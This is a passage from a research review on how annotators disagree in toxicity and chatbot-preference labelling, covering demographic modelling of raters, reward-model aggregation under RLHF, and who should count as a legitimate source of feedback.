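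To find out what the models had learned from the descriptions, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with annotators whose combination was common. The descriptions improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique combinations. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description works as an ID, and the model can learn her labeling habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. However, the datasets have only 104 to 1,481 annotators each, so a model trained on more people might still find weak group patterns.

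Part of what these models learn about a person may be just how high or low that person tends to rate. Kumar and colleagues reported that tuning a toxicity classifier to individuals improved its accuracy by 86 per cent on average. According to Gordon and colleagues, this tuning only raised or lowered the classifier's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator. That amount is much like the annotator baseline in Maurer and colleagues' analysis.

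A few examples of a person's judgements can also be more useful than a description of that person. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used Reddit users' statements about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic statements worked better than other kinds, but none worked as well as five comments the same person had written about similar cases.

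### Results that favour demographic traits

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the data that Kumar and colleagues collected and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a language model a sentence describing each annotator, such as "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female". They also tried adding the annotator's answers to a survey about their online experiences and opinions.

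| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Annotator IDs made the predictions worse, probably because Fleisig and colleagues put each ID into the text as a meaningless number. They suggest that their language model could not make good use of these numbers. Jury learning instead learned an embedding for each annotator and reached an error of 0.61 on data from the same survey.

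The lowest error in the table, 0.69, may also depend on recognising individuals. The data had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9 per cent of these sets belonged to more than one person, so a full set of answers was almost equivalent to an ID, which also makes it a threat to privacy.

The same study also tested a model given only an annotator's race, the kinds of social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was 0.79, the same as with full demographics. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, so the model could seldom have identified one person. This suggests that some of these traits themselves help predict how people rate, although race is the only demographic trait of the three. The opinion about toxic posts alone predicted ratings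 slightly better than race alone.

Zhang and Çöltekin reported much larger gains. Their model learns a representation of each annotator's combination of traits. During training, it moves two annotators' representations closer together when they give the same text the same label, and further apart when they disagree. On a hate speech dataset, its F1 score was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with separate outputs for each annotator and 0.415 for a text-only model trained on majority labels.

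Most of the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores comes from an unusually weak text-only model. When Zhang and Çöltekin represented the text with a different language model, RoBERTa, the text-only model scored 0.702 and theirs scored 0.710, a difference well within the variation between training runs. On toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, the same change reduced their model's lead from 16 points to 3. Zhang and Çöltekin did not compare their model with one that used only annotator embeddings, or with one given shuffled traits. They divided the data by text, so the same annotators appeared in training and testing, and the model may have identified people by their combinations of traits.

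Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model with several specialised parts, in which a person's traits help determine which parts predict their rating. On the toxicity data, it beat both jury learning and a model that used annotator embeddings without demographics. These comparisons don't show how much the traits contribute, because the model also uses annotator embeddings and differs in structure from both rivals. To measure that, they would need to remove the traits and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The model did worse on chatbot safety ratings, where traits were only weakly related to people's answers.

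### Why real group differences predict individuals poorly

Orlikowski and colleagues illustrate the ecological fallacy by noting that White annotators may on average be more likely to label African American English as toxic, but that this does not mean every White annotator is.

Suppose that 45 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men find a comment toxic. A survey of 1,000 women and 1,000 men would easily detect the difference. But most women and most men say "not toxic", so that is the model's best guess whether or not it knows an annotator's gender. If half the annotators are women, the guess is right 60 per cent of the time. Two people of the same gender would agree 52.5 per cent of the time on average, and a man and a woman 51.5 per cent.

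Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found a similar pattern in three real datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Overall, pairs of annotators agreed 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and belonging to the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points. They describe a label as a sum:

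label = general view of the text + shift linked to the person's traits + everything else about the person

For one person, the last term is usually much larger than the shift. Averaging the labels of *n* people keeps the shift they share but divides the variance of the last term by *n*, if their individual quirks are independent. A model could therefore predict a group's average well and still predict its members badly.

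Wang and colleagues tested this by giving language models descriptions of annotators. For models without extra training, the descriptions barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions (0.587 without them, 0.588 with them and an instruction to reason about their effect). But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

The fall in error is weaker evidence for group differences than it seems. If 40 per cent of people find a text offensive, a model that sees only the text may answer "not offensive" for everyone, so the squared error in the predicted share is 0.4², or 0.16. If irrelevant descriptions of the annotators led the model to answer "offensive" for a random 30 per cent of them, the error would fall to 0.01, even though its answers would be unrelated to who was offended. Shuffling the descriptions among annotators would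 show how much of the improvement arises this way. Wang and colleagues do have some direct evidence that the models learned about groups, because models told to reason about a person's traits partly recovered which groups tended to give higher ratings.

Demographic traits may also be more useful for some texts than for others. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, built a model that relies on the text and uses traits mainly when the text alone gives an uncertain prediction. Its gains came mostly on texts that annotators disagreed about. Traits also helped more when there was plenty of training data and the annotators in the training and test sets had similar backgrounds.

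Jury learning can use group differences too small to predict individuals, because its verdict is an average. In the example above, a single jury of 12 randomly chosen women would have a majority for "toxic" about 26 per cent of the time, and a jury of 12 men about 8 per cent. Taking the median of many juries removes this randomness, and the verdict would be "not toxic" for both groups. Replacing men with women would change the verdict only on comments where the two groups' typical juries fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

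## Disagreement in the human feedback used to train chatbots

Chatbot developers ask annotators which answers are better and usually turn the results into a single score for each answer. The score does not show whether annotators share a mild preference or hold opposite ones. In two preference datasets that researchers have examined closely, most disagreement concerned length, format and unclear requests. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement social identity explains. Some judgements may not express a lasting preference.

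### From preferences to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators compare or rate possible answers to a prompt. The developer combines their judgements, often by majority vote, and then uses them to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. A related method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and reinforcement learning, and trains the chatbot directly on preferred and rejected answers.

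Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), to the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators pick a brief answer over a detailed one 80 per cent of the time, and the other 30 per cent pick the brief answer 20 per cent of the time. Together they pick the brief answer 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). To match that rate, the reward model must score the brief answer ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, higher than the detailed one. It would learn the same gap if every annotator picked the brief answer 62 per cent of the time. Trained on each group separately, it would score the brief answer 1.39 higher for the larger group and 1.39 lower for the smaller one.

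To detect the two groups, a developer needs to know which labels came from the same annotator. Publishing how the votes split on each pair would not be enough, because two randomly chosen annotators would agree 53 per cent of the time whether the pool was divided or uniform. In the divided pool, however, the same person would make the same choice on two such pairs 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent in the uniform pool.

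If random panels of five annotators decide each pair by majority vote, A wins about 72 per cent of the time, and the gap nearly doubles to 0.93.

The last step can turn a modest gap in scores into a near-certain choice, because reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to score highly, not to match the share of people who prefer each answer. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight called β, for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.49 makes the odds more than 130 to 1, so the 30 per cent who usually want detail would almost never get it.

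### What annotators disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Each has at least 10,000 pairs of answers, with three to five annotators per pair. The researchers counted preferences as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. This happened in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. The first public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the examples with high disagreement.

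The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
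| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators or comparing their backgrounds. The results support the claim that disagreement is informative, but the study did not test whether identity explains it.

Reward models mostly failed to reflect the disagreement. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, scored answers on the annotators' scale of 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing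 and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label.

Two alternatives to ordinary models were modestly better at identifying contested pairs of answers. One predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 on this task, and it chose the preferred answer as accurately as ordinary models did. The other predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, and it scored 0.65.

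Testing can also hide disagreement, because developers often use an AI model to judge other models' answers. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner in 74 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs on which they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent, so a chatbot whose developer had chosen a cautious refusal policy would score lower.

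### Variation as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) apply the argument about human label variation to chatbots in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that, because chatbots now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, developers should treat preserving variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), since it expresses the plurality of human values.

They cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that over 30 per cent of examples in the two datasets contain disagreement. That is true of the datasets combined, but not of HelpSteer2 alone. Their other figure, that less than a quarter of the disagreement is pure error, holds for both datasets.

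Their main claim is about values, so a finding that majority labels work just as well would not refute it. The claim does depend on what people disagree about, because a dispute over how to discuss religion plausibly reflects different values, but one over bullet points may require only a formatting option.

Xu, Santosh and Plank also propose that developers define the population a chatbot will serve, recruit annotators by quota, release individual preferences, and collect ratings as well as comparisons. When an AI system must reach one decision, it could record the dissenting views beside it, as courts publish dissenting opinions.

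PRISM, a feedback dataset from 2024, follows part of this advice. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and links their ratings of chatbot answers to their profiles. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite PRISM as evidence that preferences about chatbots are subjective and depend on context. They warn that a diverse pool of raters does not help if the developer still reduces their judgements to one score.

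One study uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, while "1963" marks the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged whether answers to 107 locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one answer.

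This result is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it appears. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have met the same standard. The study does show that most people can find an answer acceptable even when it loses a vote, which a forced choice between answers would not show.

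### Does it change the trained model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of changing who gives the feedback and how researchers combine it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were abusive. About three people rated each answer.

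Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, a smaller difference than the paper's phrase "18% less toxic" suggests. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45 per cent. Race and politics had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. But Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals. The analysis gave each participant a separate baseline, as Maurer and colleagues' model did.

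The researchers then trained seven small models on different versions of the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table compares the effects of four choices. GRPO, in the last row, is a method that scores several of a model's own answers and reinforces the better ones.

| Choice | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
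| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

The raters' identity therefore mattered, but less than the technical choices. The small gender effect also needs a further check. All seven models learned from the same women and men, so their agreement does not show that a new sample would produce the same gap. Ali and colleagues could test this by shuffling people between the groups, as Orlikowski and colleagues did for models that predict annotators' labels.

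Using GPT-4o-mini to score the models also reintroduces a single standard. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Two human experts checked a sample of 50 answers, but neither the scoring nor the expert check measures which models Black users would find more emotionally aware.

The most quoted result from Ali and colleagues is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is a useful safety signal, but averaging the ratings, which also erases disagreement, worked almost as well as keeping them all (a reduction of 0.229 compared with 0.242). Majority voting reduced toxicity by 0.158, only slightly more than using one randomly chosen rating (0.146).

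A likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, which leaves no majority, and the researchers broke these ties at random. An average keeps some of the information that a random choice discards. Keeping every rating also produced about three times as many training examples as keeping one per answer, and the researchers do not report a comparison with equal amounts of data. The experiment is good evidence against this form of majority voting, but it does not show that preserving disagreement works better than a sensible average. Lower toxicity also does not mean the model serves minority groups better.

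### Asking annotators about their identity

For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger and colleagues asked annotators how their backgrounds affected particular judgements. Thirty crowdworkers described their ethnicity, gender and ability and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare, highlighted the passages that mattered, and marked which parts of their identity had shaped their view. Five also gave interviews.

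The same person often drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the skincare one. Others, including a man who said he had never experienced discrimination in hiring, judged by imagining themselves in someone else's position. One woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants.

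The categories participants selected did not always match their reasoning. One woman wrote mainly about class and income but selected gender. The task led some participants to revisit painful memories or feel guilty about their advantages, and others wrote almost nothing. It took an average of 32 minutes for two texts, so Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving it for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

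The study shows how people explain their judgements when asked to think about identity, but it cannot show that identity caused those judgements. Participants spent the first part of the task thinking about their identity, the final question assumed that identity had an influence, and no comparison group rated the texts without these prompts.

### Answers without a lasting preference

That problem is part of a broader objection from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Before developers decide how to combine preferences, they argue, they should check that annotators have any. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that the same people may answer differently months later. The paper sorts annotators' responses into four types:

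- A non-attitude has no opinion behind it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference forms on the spot and depends on what the question brings to mind. It carries some information, but developers should improve the question.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. Developers should fix the task or screen annotators.
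- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings. Developers should train on it and preserve real differences between people.

To tell them apart, developers can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or compare a person's ratings of items that involve the same value. None of these checks detects annotators who consistently interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check.

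In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 57 per cent of them as non-attitudes. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, the figure does not mean that most feedback consists of non-attitudes.

They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

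Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Filtering makes the labels stricter because the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

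The filter compares annotators with themselves, so it would keep someone who is alone in holding a minority view but answers consistently. Aroyo and Welty's test for poor workers could have removed that person. The filter is also unlikely to remove most of any one social group, because annotators' demographics, ideology and psychology explained little of their inconsistency.

But minority views need not follow demographic lines, and the filter favours strict raters. This may partly reflect how people use the scale. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. The filter could therefore discard a sincere, more permissive view.

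Rewording creates another risk, because someone must decide which prompts are equivalent. Suppose two prompts differ only in one word, which outsiders consider a harmless synonym but members of a community recognise as a slur. Those members would have a good reason to rate the prompts differently, but the filter would count them as inconsistent raters. Repeating identical items avoids this problem. A developer could also compare the range of opinions before and after filtering, and check whether the filter removes people who hold an unusual view at a higher rate than others.

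### Whose feedback should count

Better measurement would not settle how a developer should respond to real disagreement. Coyne argues that this depends on the annotators' role. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or hold some authority over how the chatbot behaves. Each role implies a different response to the 70–30 split between people who prefer brief and detailed answers.

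| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | What to do with the split |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Treat departures from the designers' view as errors |
| Supply evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | A majority vote may be reasonable |
| Supply evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Keep the split, because it is what the developer wants to measure |
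| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Use a fair procedure, such as majority rule or added weight for small groups |

Whether a developer may remove inconsistent annotators also depends on the annotators' role. If their role is to supply evidence, it makes sense to exclude non-attitudes (answers from people without a settled opinion), because they are poor evidence. The case for exclusion is much weaker if annotators have authority because they represent the public, since elections also count the votes of people with unsettled opinions.

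Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. Designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, people with relevant knowledge can judge advice on medication doses, and a community's members can show what it finds offensive. Politically controversial questions call for a representative body with real authority. The boundaries between these categories are open to dispute, so whoever sorts the questions has much of the power. For example, Coyne classes the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election as politically controversial, while accepting that it has a factual answer.

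Developers can also mix incompatible roles for annotators. If a company selects annotators who agree with its staff and then presents the results as the public's view, it shifts responsibility for its own decisions onto the annotators.

In 2022, leading developers described their annotators' role in some detail. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators whose labels agreed with their own, using a soft threshold of 75 per cent. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement, although they discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel. According to a 2025 analysis cited by Xu, Santosh and Plank, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. That analysis predates any disclosures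 made in 2026.
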